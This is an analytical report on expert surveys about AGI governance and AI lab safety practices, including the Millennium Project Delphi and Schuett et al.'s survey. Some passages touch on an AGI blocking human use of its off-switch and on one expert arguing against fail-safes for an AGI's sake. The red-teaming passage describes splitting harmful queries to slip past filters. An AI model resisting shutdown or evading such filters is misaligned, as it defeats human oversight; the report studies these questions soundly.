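Giving experts equal weight is easy to defend when nobody knows who the better judges are. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method to identify them, which he called the classical model. Researchers add test questions whose answers they know but the experts don't, such as how many incidents of a certain kind a regulator recorded last year. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and below the high value 95% of the time.

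The model gives each expert two scores. Calibration, C, measures how well these percentages fit the true answers. It is approximately the probability that an expert whose percentages were accurate would do at least this badly through bad luck. Informativeness, I, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread of probability over all plausible values. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they were useless. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

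wᵢ = CᵢIᵢ / (C₁I₁ + C₂I₂ + … + CₙIₙ)

The full model also gives no weight at all to experts whose calibration is below a set minimum.

For example, two experts might each answer ten test questions. The true answer falls outside the first expert's range on two questions, once on each side, and otherwise falls equally often above and below the middle value. This is close to the one miss in ten that the expert claimed, and the calibration score is 0.83. The second expert gives narrower ranges, misses on four questions, twice on each side, and scores 0.10. If their informativeness scores are 1 and 2, multiplying calibration by informativeness gives 0.83 and 0.20, so their weights are about 0.8 and 0.2.

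Now the researchers ask how often a safeguard will fail next year. The first expert's answer implies a 10% chance of more than five failures, and the second's implies 40%. With equal weights the pooled probability is 25%. With Cooke's weights it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%.

Calibration has much more influence on the weights than informativeness does. If the second expert had missed on six questions instead of four, again equally on each side, the calibration score would have dropped to about 0.002 and the expert's weight to less than 1%. That is a severe penalty for two more misses, which could partly be luck when there are only ten questions. The method also assumes that people who do well on the test questions will do well on the real one. This is reasonable when both concern, say, the failure rates of similar pumps, but harder to believe when the test questions are about last year's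 incidents and the real one is about a kind of AI system that nobody has built.

### Questions without an answer key

Cooke's method cannot be used for questions of value, such as whether developers should have to admit outside auditors, because there is no known answer against which to score experts. If researchers scored experts against the majority's opinion instead, they would give more weight to people who agreed with it, and so produce the consensus they claimed to measure. Giving more weight to senior people, or to those with the most at stake, means deciding whose values should count more. Equal weights also involve that decision, because whoever chooses eight engineers and four lawyers for a panel gives the engineers twice as many votes as the lawyers.

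Saeri and colleagues think their panel's disagreements about who is vulnerable to AI risks are largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve them. They think the disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, because they depend on how one weighs direct against distant causes of harm and on where legal liability should lie. Data on past incidents might therefore bring experts closer to agreement on vulnerability but not on responsibility.

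Instead of a weighted average, researchers can publish the whole distribution of ratings. Schuett and colleagues did this for each of their 50 statements, alongside means on a scale from −2 to 2. They also reported the share of people who answered "I don't know", which was 25.5% for a statement on managing risk across the whole company. The means exclude these answers, so readers can see from the distribution that the mean for that statement covers only about three-quarters of the people who responded to it.

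Disagreement deserves as much space in the results as agreement. According to the map of earlier reviews, up to 40% of experts may not share a published consensus, and readers usually don't learn who these experts are or what they think. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the items that don't reach consensus. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a 2026 study with an 85% threshold, kept such items and reported them as areas of divergence.

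The experts' reasons show whether evidence could settle a disagreement. A successful trial might persuade experts who rated item A low because they doubted it would work, but not those who feared it would give a government too much power over companies.

Results by subgroup can show which groups disagree. If all seven high ratings for item A came from company staff and all five low ones from academics, that would be more useful to know than any average. Schuett and colleagues found a mean agreement of 1.54 among respondents from AGI labs and 1.16 among academics, though no single statement showed a significant difference between the sectors. Schifano and Niederberger pass on advice to analyse subgroups separately when each has 15 to 20 members, so a panel of twelve is too small for this. Schuett and colleagues released their ratings but withheld respondents' sectors and genders to protect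 their identities, so other researchers can't check the comparison between sectors.

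## What did the Millennium Project's study of AGI conditions ask and find?

The Millennium Project began its study of AGI governance by collecting the views of 55 well-known people on 22 questions. A larger, more varied panel then rated possible rules in an online Real-Time Delphi. Finally, five authors wrote scenarios of how AGI governance might turn out by 2035. The study presented Glenn's idea of initial conditions to many other people, although Glenn and his colleagues wrote most of the material those people saw.

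### The 22 questions and the 55 experts

A steering committee at the project wrote the questions after reviewing articles, conference proceedings and online sources. The questions cover how AGI might emerge, which values it should have, how countries could govern it and how people could keep control of it. At least nine have close counterparts among the 13 questions in Glenn's February 2023 paper for the European Commission. He wrote that paper in parallel with the project's work, so either set of questions may have drawn on the other.

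The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for this first phase. Two of the 55 experts, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, belong to the Institute, and Tegmark defends the 2023 call for a pause in the most advanced AI development in his entry.

The Millennium Project wrote in its second report that it had submitted the questions to 55 leading experts from six countries and regions. But according to its 2023 slides, *27th Anniversary Planning Committee Meeting*, the project had interviewed about 25 people and documented the views of another 30. The slides list Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as taking part "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". When the Millennium Project announced its combined report in 2026, it described all 55 as interviewees.

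The distinction matters because someone quoted from a podcast has not considered the question. If Altman's entry leaves out a safeguard, he may oppose it, or the podcast host may never have brought it up.

### Conflicting answers on initial conditions

The third question was which initial conditions, rules and guardrails would keep a superintelligence from emerging against humanity's interest. The Millennium Project printed 20 answers, some of which directly contradict each other.

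Yudong Yang of Alibaba wants a regulatory agency, standards for testing and certification, rules on data, and ways for people to oversee a system and intervene. David Kelley of AGI Lab, a research group, accepts safety standards only if researchers develop them. He rejects mandated oversight and wants an AGI without fail-safe mechanisms, which he associates with humans enslaving it. He thinks very little matters more than achieving AGI as soon as possible, so he worries most that someone might govern or pause the research.

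Yang and Kelley disagree partly about facts, such as whether researchers would police themselves. But Kelley also gives moral weight to the interests of any system that can think and feel. If an AGI has such interests, giving people a switch to stop it at will could wrong the AGI, and testing how well the switch works couldn't settle whether this is wrong.

Elon Musk argues that AI needs a government regulator, as food, drugs and aircraft do. Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI network SingularityNET, expects AGI to turn out better without heavy government control. He thinks an AGI's written ethical principles matter less than who controls it and what work it does while it develops. An AI used during its development to teach children and help doctors might become a benevolent superintelligence, but one used for spying and killing might not. If he is right, inspecting an AGI's design before release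 would miss much of what shapes it.

Experts who agreed that values matter disagreed about where in a system they belong. Francesca Rossi of IBM wants developers to build values in from the start instead of filtering out bad behaviour later. Vint Cerf wants a "superego" that checks whether each output suits its context, which is a kind of filter. A developer could do both, but for Rossi the filter alone would not be enough. Tallinn would avoid relying on one opaque model and use language models for limited tasks, such as communication, inside a more structured system, which might make some of the system's properties more certain.

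Few of the answers meet Glenn's requirement that an outside auditor be able to check them. For example, the science fiction author Karl Schroeder proposes that an AGI should either have no self-awareness or experience itself as dependent on humanity or the Earth's ecosystem, but no auditor today could verify either condition.

At least one respondent, an anonymous expert at the Jing Dong AI Research Institute in China, seems to have answered a different question by listing abilities an AGI would need in order to work, such as adjusting its own parameters and choosing its own strategies. Kelley also began by remarking that the key conditions for AGI are already present. Both took "initial conditions" to include the prerequisites for building an AGI, so Cerf had reason to find the term unclear.

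The project published the answers one after another, without ratings or replies. This was reasonable for a phase meant to identify the issues, but it leaves no way to tell how much support any answer had. The Millennium Project's press summary of its AGI work, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*, nevertheless calls for a UN convention and an agency to enforce it. It adds that governance may need extraordinary enforcement powers, potentially including military capabilities. Some of the 55 would probably agree, but Kelley and Goertzel clearly would not.

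### The Delphi panel

The Real-Time Delphi ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The project recruited the panel through its nodes (local groups around the world) and other contacts, and posted an open invitation to anyone studying or working on the future of AGI governance.

According to the Millennium Project, 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question, so at most 229 people gave ratings. That leaves 109 who signed in without answering, although the report gives the number as 113. The project defends counting them on the grounds that reading the proposals had educational value. Later descriptions don't distinguish between people who read the proposals and people who answered questions. The project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2025) calls the study a survey of 335 people, and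 its current web page, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, says 335 people assessed the rules.

The panel was 39% European, 22% North American, 19% Latin American, 17% Asian and 3% African. Among those who gave their gender, 76% were men. The list of participants includes international lawyers, consultants, many futurists, two science fiction authors, a Microsoft employee, a member of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Stuart Russell. It also includes Glenn, the project's leader, and Theodore Gordon, who co-designed the real-time method, both listed under the project's name. They may have signed in without rating anything, but if they did rate, Glenn was judging proposals he had helped to write.

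### Ratings of the 41 items

Participants rated 42 items, arranged in six blocks of seven, on a scale up to 10. One item was just "Others". The project ranked the other 41 by the share of respondents who rated them 9 or 10.

| Item | Share rating it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot turn off the human-controlled off-switch, or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
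| No operation or changes by unauthorised persons or machines | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that violates its operating rules | 70% |
| No subliminal or psychological techniques to manipulate people | 68% |
| Users keep a log of AGI use, like a flight recorder | 33% |
| UN governance software in all AGIs, continually updated | 33% |
| Software embedded in the AGI for continuous real-time auditing | 29% |
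| A rich self-reflective and compassionate capability | 29% |
| A UN agency that learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

Twenty-one of the 41 items got a 9 or 10 from more than half of the respondents. The project set no consensus threshold.

The measure counts only ratings of 9 or 10, so an 8 counts the same as a 1. One participant called several items sound but gave two of them an 8, doubting that the UN could carry them out. The project published no mean, median or full distribution for the 41 items, so readers can't tell whether the 71% who did not give real-time auditing a 9 or 10 disliked it or gave it an 8.

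It is also unclear what a high rating means, because some participants rated how desirable an item was, some rated how feasible it was, and at least one scored tactically. One participant liked the idea of embedded UN software but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Another gave a 10 to watching for signs of superintelligence, partly to make discussion of the subject more likely. Separate scales for desirability and feasibility, as in a policy Delphi, would have helped.

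The project also did not publish how many people rated each item. It reports 2,109 answers in total, including both ratings and comments. If 180 people had rated all 41 items, there would be more than 7,000 ratings alone. The project may have counted each block of seven as a single answer, or far fewer people may have rated each item.

The five highest-rated items all concern what an AGI may do or who may control it. One participant rated the block with the rules on identification and manipulation higher than earlier blocks because its rules were clear and applied strictly to the AGI. Participants gave less support to items that required outside software inside the machine or gave a particular job to an international agency.

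Continuous auditing, one of Glenn's main demands, did poorly in one wording and better in two others. Embedded software for real-time auditing, connected to national governance systems, got 29%. National licensing that includes continuous audit systems got 44%. Built-in audit software that pauses an AGI after unexpected behaviour, so people can find out why, got 55%. The panel may have accepted built-in monitoring more readily than a continuous connection to governments. But the items were in different blocks, possibly with different raters, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

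### Written objections

In four of the six blocks, the project asked what a UN agency should do when it certifies national licences. Participants who wanted no such agency could object only by giving low ratings or writing a comment. The project states in its summary that most of the panel agreed governance must be both global and national. None of the 41 items covered this point, so the statement seems to rest on the comments, which project staff condensed before publication.

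In many of the comments, participants doubted that the UN could enforce anything. They cited land mines, nuclear proliferation and broken pledges on greenhouse gases, and one added that AGI would be much harder for inspectors to see than weapons are. Others expected compulsory software to bind only those who obey the law anyway. One participant feared that compulsory registration would drive developers into secrecy, and proposed offering early access to the best chips to those who agree to be monitored. This is among the more useful suggestions because it gives developers a reason to comply that doesn't depend on the UN's power to punish.

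All six blocks were limited to non-military AGI, and several participants thought this left out the main danger. One predicted that AGI would emerge first from unregulated military research. Another saw a contradiction in asking an agency that licenses civilian systems to deter an arms race. Although 66% rated deterring arms races a 9 or 10, the licensing system in the questionnaire would not cover military laboratories.

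The requirement that developers prove safety before they get a licence received 57%. One participant who supported it found "safety" too vague and suggested starting with red lines, such as self-replication and advising terrorists on how to design biological weapons. Developers would then have to prove formally that a system will not cross them. Others doubted that anyone could prove alignment with human values, because people cannot prove it even about each other. Red lines are easier to audit, but they cover only dangers that someone has thought of.

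Even the off-switch had critics, who pointed out that shutting down an AGI that runs a hospital or a power grid could do great damage, and that an attacker could use the switch. One critic suggested switching off modules instead of the whole system. These objections apply to a badly designed switch and don't show that people would be safer without one.

Sixty percent of the panel gave a rating of 9 or 10 to respecting the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. Although one participant objected that Asimov himself repeatedly showed the laws to be insufficient and contradictory, the project recommended them to developers.

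Some participants replied to earlier comments, so at least a few used the Real-Time Delphi as intended. For example, when one participant worried that a superintelligence might emerge by stealth, another agreed and said this was why people should monitor for early signs. The project published no figures on how many participants returned or changed a rating.

### Five models of global governance

The panel also rated how effective five governance models would be, and here the project published the full distribution.

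| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Published share high or very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A multi-stakeholder body working with a system of narrow AIs | 90 | 54 | 35 | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency, with some functions left to existing UN and trade bodies | 85 | 54 | 45 | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 84 | 57 | 46 | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 75 | 41 | 64 | 42% |
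| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 78 | 63 | 49 | 41% |

In the leading model, a body of governments, companies, academics and others sets the requirements, and narrow AI systems carry them out and report back. The model got 90 favourable ratings out of 179, or 50.3%. The published figure of 51% comes from adding two rounded percentages. With one fewer favourable rating, the model would not have had a majority. One participant liked the idea but wondered which people could follow millions of AGI developments and uses, and another doubted that a narrow AI could tell whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle.

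The Millennium Project credits the chip-centre model to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued that AI developers should stop. The model ranks fourth by favourable ratings but received the most unfavourable ratings, 64 out of 180. It would rank last by favourable minus unfavourable ratings. Critics argued that a gaming computer can already run AI systems, that the centres would attract hackers, and that states outside the treaty could build an unregulated AGI.

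Participants gave almost the same support to a UN agency and to an AGI that nobody owns, though the two models rest on very different ideas of control. Commenting on the ownerless model, one participant wrote that without ownership there is no accountability. Participants rated each model separately, so the same person could have rated both highly, and the ratings cannot show which model the panel would have picked. At most, they show that no model had more than lukewarm support.

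When the study asked participants for their own governance models, they proposed copying aviation, where countries license and inspect under international coordination, or medicines, where the producer must test a product and regulators can revoke its licence. The project printed these proposals at length but did not ask the panel to rate them.

### The origin of the items

*Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025) presents both phases. According to the publisher's description, the project's team analysed the 55 experts' views to create a list of potential regulations, which an international panel then rated. However, Glenn had already published a list of 18 possible initial conditions in February 2023, and at least ten of them have recognisable counterparts in the questionnaire. Several of the experts' answers mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released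 the following month, so Glenn cannot have taken the earlier list from those answers.

| Glenn's list, February 2023 | Questionnaire, November 2023 | Share at 9 or 10 | Recommendation, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI cannot turn off its own off-switch | AGI cannot turn off the human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% | AGI cannot turn its own power switch on or off without a set procedure |
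| No subliminal manipulation for nefarious purposes | No subliminal or psychological manipulation | 68% | The same, except by mutual consent |
| Distinguish how we act from how we should act | The same | 45% | The same |
| Self-replication with human supervision | Self-improvement and self-replication with human supervision | 41% | Supervision for self-replication, guidelines for self-improvement |
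| Log of changes to the neural network, like a flight recorder | Log of AGI use, kept by users, like a flight recorder | 33% | The same |
| Able to be continuously audited | Real-time auditing by embedded software | 29% | The same |

Glenn originally proposed a flight recorder that would record changes to the AGI's neural network but explicitly not all of its activity. The questionnaire instead described one that would require users to record what they do with the AGI, and one participant objected that this invites violations of privacy. Some of the resistance behind the 33% may therefore be to the questionnaire's version rather than to Glenn's.

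The questionnaire left out another of his conditions, the developer's design records. The November 2023 slides still mention a log kept by "developers and users", but the questionnaire mentions only users, so the panel never rated this condition, which is one of the easiest to audit.

A few items come from the first phase. Goertzel had asked for an AGI with a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability", and the questionnaire repeated the phrase word for word. 29% of respondents rated it 9 or 10. One participant said that compassion varies between cultures and should be replaced with something measurable.

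The panel's comments also seem to have changed some of the wording. One participant suggested separating self-improvement from self-replication, and the recommendations do so. Another noted that promoting healthy behaviour can be a form of manipulation, and the final text allows psychological techniques by mutual consent, giving a weight-loss programme as the example. These changes closely match the comments, though the project may have had other reasons for them.

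Even so, the panel mainly judged a list that the project had largely written. The off-switch's 75% rating is real support, regardless of who proposed it. But the ratings cannot show which conditions the panel would have named without a list, or that several groups arrived at the same conditions independently. David Wood, a futurist connected with the project, ran a separate open survey that gave participants more room to contribute ideas. In Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, he announced that their comments could lead to new questions in later rounds. The project could similarly have collected participants' proposals first and then had the panel rate them.

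### From ratings to recommendations

The recommendations include all five of the lowest-rated items in the first table above. Learning from weapons treaties, the lowest-rated of all 41 items, is first on the list for the UN. Real-time auditing and compassion are on the list for developers, and the flight recorder is on the lists for both governments and users.

The ratings evidently did not decide what went into the recommendations. The highest-rated item, with 75%, would have barred an AGI from blocking a person who tried to reach its power switch. The recommendation about switches instead follows an item with 66%, under which an AGI cannot turn its own power switch on or off. An AGI could comply with that and still block a person from reaching the switch. Two other items, with 70% and 65%, would have required a way to shut down an AGI that breaks its rules, but the closest recommendation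 is software that pauses the AGI after unexpected behaviour.

The Millennium Project has a case for a broad list. It introduces the entries as potential rules that "should be considered", and it wrote the report for people who make decisions, advise others or educate the public. Leaving out a good idea may be worse for these readers than including a doubtful one, which they can reject later. A minority may also understand an item better than the majority does. Three in ten participants is a large share to ignore, particularly when some of the others may have given an 8.

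This would be a good defence if readers could see which entries had strong support, but the project's summary gives a percentage for each governance model and none for the requirements. A minister who reads only the summary will read that an AGI should identify its output as AI and that it should be compassionate, but won't see that the panel rated these very differently. The report is titled "Requirements" and its summary is headed "Recommendations", and both words suggest more than ideas to consider.

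### The book and the scenarios

The book appeared in August 2025. Besides the results of the first two phases, it contains Glenn's conclusions and a scenario for 2050 in which AGI frees people from needing to work for a living. The project published a version of that scenario in 2020, before the study. The publisher describes a panel from 47 countries, compared with 65 in the 2024 report, and advertises the thinking of "300 AGI experts". That description is overstated, because the project deliberately included people who were not AGI specialists, and 109 people signed in without answering.

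For the third phase, Goertzel, Wood, Glenn, Mariana Todorova and José Cordeiro wrote five scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035, which the Millennium Project describes as ranging from failure to success. Todorova, Wood and Cordeiro lead or help lead the project's national nodes in Bulgaria, the United Kingdom and Venezuela, respectively. Goertzel had supplied the wording of the item on compassion, and the questionnaire named his company as an example of the model in which nobody owns the AGI.

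Three shorter sketches in Glenn's 2023 paper show what scenarios can add to a list of conditions. In the first, countries agree on a treaty, and Interpol may freeze any AGI that is unlicensed, or that fails an audit and does not shut itself down. In the second, people merge with AGI through brain implants. In the third, governments, companies and criminals build rival AGIs under a treaty without enforcement powers, and a superintelligence emerges from their interactions before anyone notices. In the first sketch, the UN uses an AGI to help govern the others, because only an AGI can keep up with them. Somebody then has to make sure that this AGI meets the conditions too, a problem that a list would hide.

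A scenario can expose such a gap, but it does not show how likely success or failure is, or whether a particular condition would determine the outcome. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) combines all three phases of the study and ends with the five scenarios. By then the study had led to Glenn's appointment as chair of an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly.

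## Which safety practices do experts want from AI developers?

Many of the Millennium Project's items needed a treaty, a UN agency or an actual AGI before anyone could act on them. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked what AGI labs should do, which a company can start on at once. They defined AGI labs as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also included Microsoft and Meta because both do similar research.

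### The 2023 survey

The researchers invited 92 experts, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Twenty-five worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, though people could name more than one sector. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic.

Schuett and colleagues drew up 50 statements from what labs were already doing or had announced, proposals in the literature and conversations with colleagues. Nearly all described something AGI labs "should" do. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or said they didn't know. They had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. The panel gave 2,285 ratings, about 45 per person. That leaves roughly 15 seconds to read and judge each statement, which is long enough to recognise and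 approve of a familiar idea but not to weigh it against the alternatives.

The mean agreement across all 50 statements was 1.39, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Respondents disagreed most often (16.2%) with the statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing model.

### The leading practices

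Five practices had both the highest mean scores and 98% agreement, meaning all but one of the 51 panelists agreed. To see what these practices involve, suppose a developer is about to release a model with extensive knowledge of biology.

In a pre-deployment risk assessment (mean 1.9), the developer works out how the model could cause harm, how likely and serious each harm is, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the developer might conclude that the worst danger is the model helping a user with little training to grow a pathogen.

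Dangerous-capability evaluations (1.9) supply evidence for that assessment. Testers check whether the model can do particular harmful things, such as guide someone through a laboratory procedure, manipulate people or seek power. Failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further tests would show a worrying level of ability, although the tests so far had not clearly done so.

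For a third-party model audit (1.8), the developer commissions an outside body to examine the model before release. The auditors may mostly run the same capability tests, but they have less to gain from a good result. The audit's usefulness depends on how much access the auditors get and who can dismiss them, and the survey statement covered neither.

Red teaming (1.8) means asking outsiders to attack the model. They might disguise a question about a pathogen as part of a novel, or spread it over twenty harmless-looking requests. Evaluators usually work through a prepared set of tasks, but a red team improvises, so it can find failures nobody thought to test for, though it can't show that it has found them all.

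Usage restrictions (1.8) control who can use the model, what they can use it for, and whether it can access the internet. The developer of the biology model could filter questions and answers, as several companies did in 2025 for queries about weapons. It could also limit access to the full model to researchers whose identity it has checked.

These five practices overlap so much that the panel's support for them is not really five separate findings. None of them settles what a developer should do after a bad result. The closest statement, with a mean of 1.6, was that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but people who agree with that may have very different ideas of what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous.

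### The weakest items and the views of laboratory staff

The statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model had the lowest mean score, 0.4, and was the only one without majority support. The published percentages imply that 42% agreed and 13% disagreed, so the low score reflects indecision more than opposition. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during the survey, participants named antitrust law as an obstacle to practices that require labs to cooperate. This concern may have lowered the rating.

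Avoiding jumps in capability came next, at 0.6. A lab that followed this rule would have to hold back its best model until its rivals had nearly caught up, or release weaker versions first. Either way, it would give up a lead over competitors that hadn't promised to do the same.

Lab staff agreed with the statements more strongly than academics did (a mean of 1.54 against 1.16), which is surprising because the labs would have to pay for the practices. Schuett and colleagues suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. The difference may also reflect how the statements and respondents were chosen. Some statements came from the labs' own practices and plans, so lab staff were partly approving what their employers already did or planned to do. The researchers also looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, so the lab respondents probably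 worked on safety and might have answered differently from, for example, product managers at the same companies.

The difference is also less certain than the published p-value, below 0.001, suggests. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other. With one observation per person, 25 lab staff and 13 academics would form only 325 pairs, but the published statistic is 325,295, so the researchers must have treated each of some 1,700 ratings as a separate observation. But one person's 45 ratings are not independent, because somebody who likes safety practices in general will rate most of them highly. The gap may well be real, but the evidence for it comes from only 38 people.

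Lab staff did not agree more on everything.

| AGI labs should… | All | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| notify a state actor before deployment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| notify parties whom a model will harm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
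| notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Lab staff favoured scrutiny by fellow researchers but were less supportive than others of telling a government. They were also less supportive of pausing development when dangerous capabilities are found (a mean of 1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else). None of these differences is statistically significant, and in groups this small two or three people can change a mean considerably. If the pattern is real, lab staff are more reluctant about the practices most likely to delay a release than their high average suggests.

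### A list that everyone endorses

The survey doesn't help a small developer choose between an outside audit and two employees to run its own capability tests if it can afford only one. The two practices have means of 1.8 and 1.9, a gap that five respondents could produce by each changing their answer by one point. The means also measure how strongly respondents agreed that labs should adopt a practice, not how much harm it would prevent or at what cost. Respondents didn't have to give up one practice to get another, and some may have agreed because people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes.

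A developer that releases powerful models without any risk assessment can't defend itself by claiming that experts are divided. Schuett and colleagues sensibly recommend that labs compare their own practices with the list to find gaps. They single out risk governance as a likely gap, because in 2023 they found no public sign that labs had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team.

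A lab could close many of these gaps with little effort. For example, a third-party audit could give the auditor two days with a model or three months. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, but they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because others can work out the details of practices that already have broad support. That is reasonable for a first survey. But people who agree on an audit in principle may disagree about the auditor's access, the cost or the right to stop a release, all of which a developer has to decide. The statements also gave no dates for adopting the practices, so one respondent may have been thinking of the coming year and another of the period just before AGI.

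When the researchers asked what was missing from the list, respondents suggested 50 more practices. Only two, an internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause, came from more than one person. A merge-and-assist clause is a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. The small overlap suggests that there was no obvious next practice to add, but it doesn't show that the experts had little in common, because the practices most of them would have named first were already on the list.

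### Effectiveness against particular risks

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, surveyed experts on how well safety measures work against different risks, which is useful for small developers to know. General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and systemic risks are those that could affect a whole society, for example by disrupting its infrastructure or elections. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 took part. They came from five fields: AI safety; critical infrastructure; democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; and discrimination and bias.

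The experts judged 27 measures from the literature against four areas of risk, and three measures ranked highest. The first was to report safety incidents and share security information, so that companies can learn from each other's accidents and near misses. The other two were third-party audits and risk assessments, both before deployment. In every risk area, more than 60% of experts agreed that these measures would be effective.

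This figure doesn't mean that support has fallen from the 98% reported in 2023, because the two surveys asked different questions. Schuett and colleagues asked partly for a value judgement, while Uuk and colleagues asked about effectiveness. An expert can believe that every lab owes the public a risk assessment and still doubt that the assessment will do much to prevent discrimination.

Uuk and colleagues only partly separated effectiveness from feasibility. Experts rated effectiveness on a scale, but could address feasibility only by choosing a "not feasible" option. This keeps a clearly impossible measure from getting a high rating for effectiveness, but it doesn't record degrees of difficulty. If few experts chose the option, that shows they thought the measure was possible, but not that they thought it would be easy.

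The survey also asked each expert to choose a preferred combination of up to ten of the 27 measures. This is much closer to the small developer's problem, because choosing one measure can mean leaving out another. More than 40% of experts included each of the three leading measures. If everyone had picked ten at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the combinations, so a share just over 40% would be only slightly above chance. Ten measures is also a lot for a small company, and a limit of three would have forced harder choices.

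It is difficult to judge from the study how much experts from different fields disagree, because Uuk and colleagues break the effectiveness ratings down by risk area and not by the experts' own field. If experts rate audits higher for biological weapons than for bias, experts in all fields may agree on that difference. Only the choices of up to ten measures are split by field. With 76 experts in five fields, the average group has about 15 people, so one person's choice shifts a group's figure by almost seven percentage points. A larger panel in which experts from every field rated every risk could show whether specialists in bias trust audits less than specialists in weapons do.

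Uuk and colleagues' survey design is better for deciding what to do first, while Schuett and colleagues' is better for finding out which omissions experts would consider negligent. Third-party audits and pre-deployment risk assessments did well in both surveys, which is stronger evidence of expert support than a high score in either alone. Incident reporting also had strong support, with a mean score of 1.7 in 2023, just below the highest-rated practices.

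### Audits by law and audits by choice

Support for audits looks much weaker when experts are asked about legislation. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round RAND Delphi study with 24 US-based experts. The panel judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures by how much they might lead developers to make a catastrophe less likely. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what were among the least promising. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards.

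The experts in 2023 wanted labs to commission audits, whereas the RAND panel considered a law that would require them. An expert could favour audits but reject the law, for instance because it might write today's poor tests into law or because it wouldn't pass. The panel rated measures on feasibility as well as desirability, and it thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. The law's low ranking therefore doesn't show that the panel expected audits to miss dangers.

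Over the three rounds, the panel became more sceptical that most of the categories were feasible. This is a little unusual, because panels in this field tend to approve of what they are shown. The arguments the panellists read may explain the shift, and so may the political news, since the study ran in January and February 2025, as a new administration took office in Washington. Romanosky and colleagues suggest working on measures that don't need the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from lawsuits when they test a model in good faith. This advice is practical, but voluntary measures reach only companies that agree to them, and the developer most in need of an audit may decline.

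### Priorities for research

Some practices that experts recommend depend on methods that don't yet work well. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Expert Survey* which technical research would most improve those methods. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written key publications, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025.

The respondents could rate up to 105 areas of research, from 1 to 5, on two statements. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues call the first importance and the second tractability, and multiply the two means:

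promise = importance × tractability

| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for CBRN dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
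| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

People rated only the areas they knew, about five each on average, so the leading area's rank is based on just three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one of the three people who rated its importance had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", its promise score would have fallen to 19.8 and its rank from first to third. If that person had answered "neutral", it would have dropped out of the top five. The result for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, depends less on any one rating. That area had nine ratings on each scale, and it would still have ranked fourth if one of them had been a point lower.

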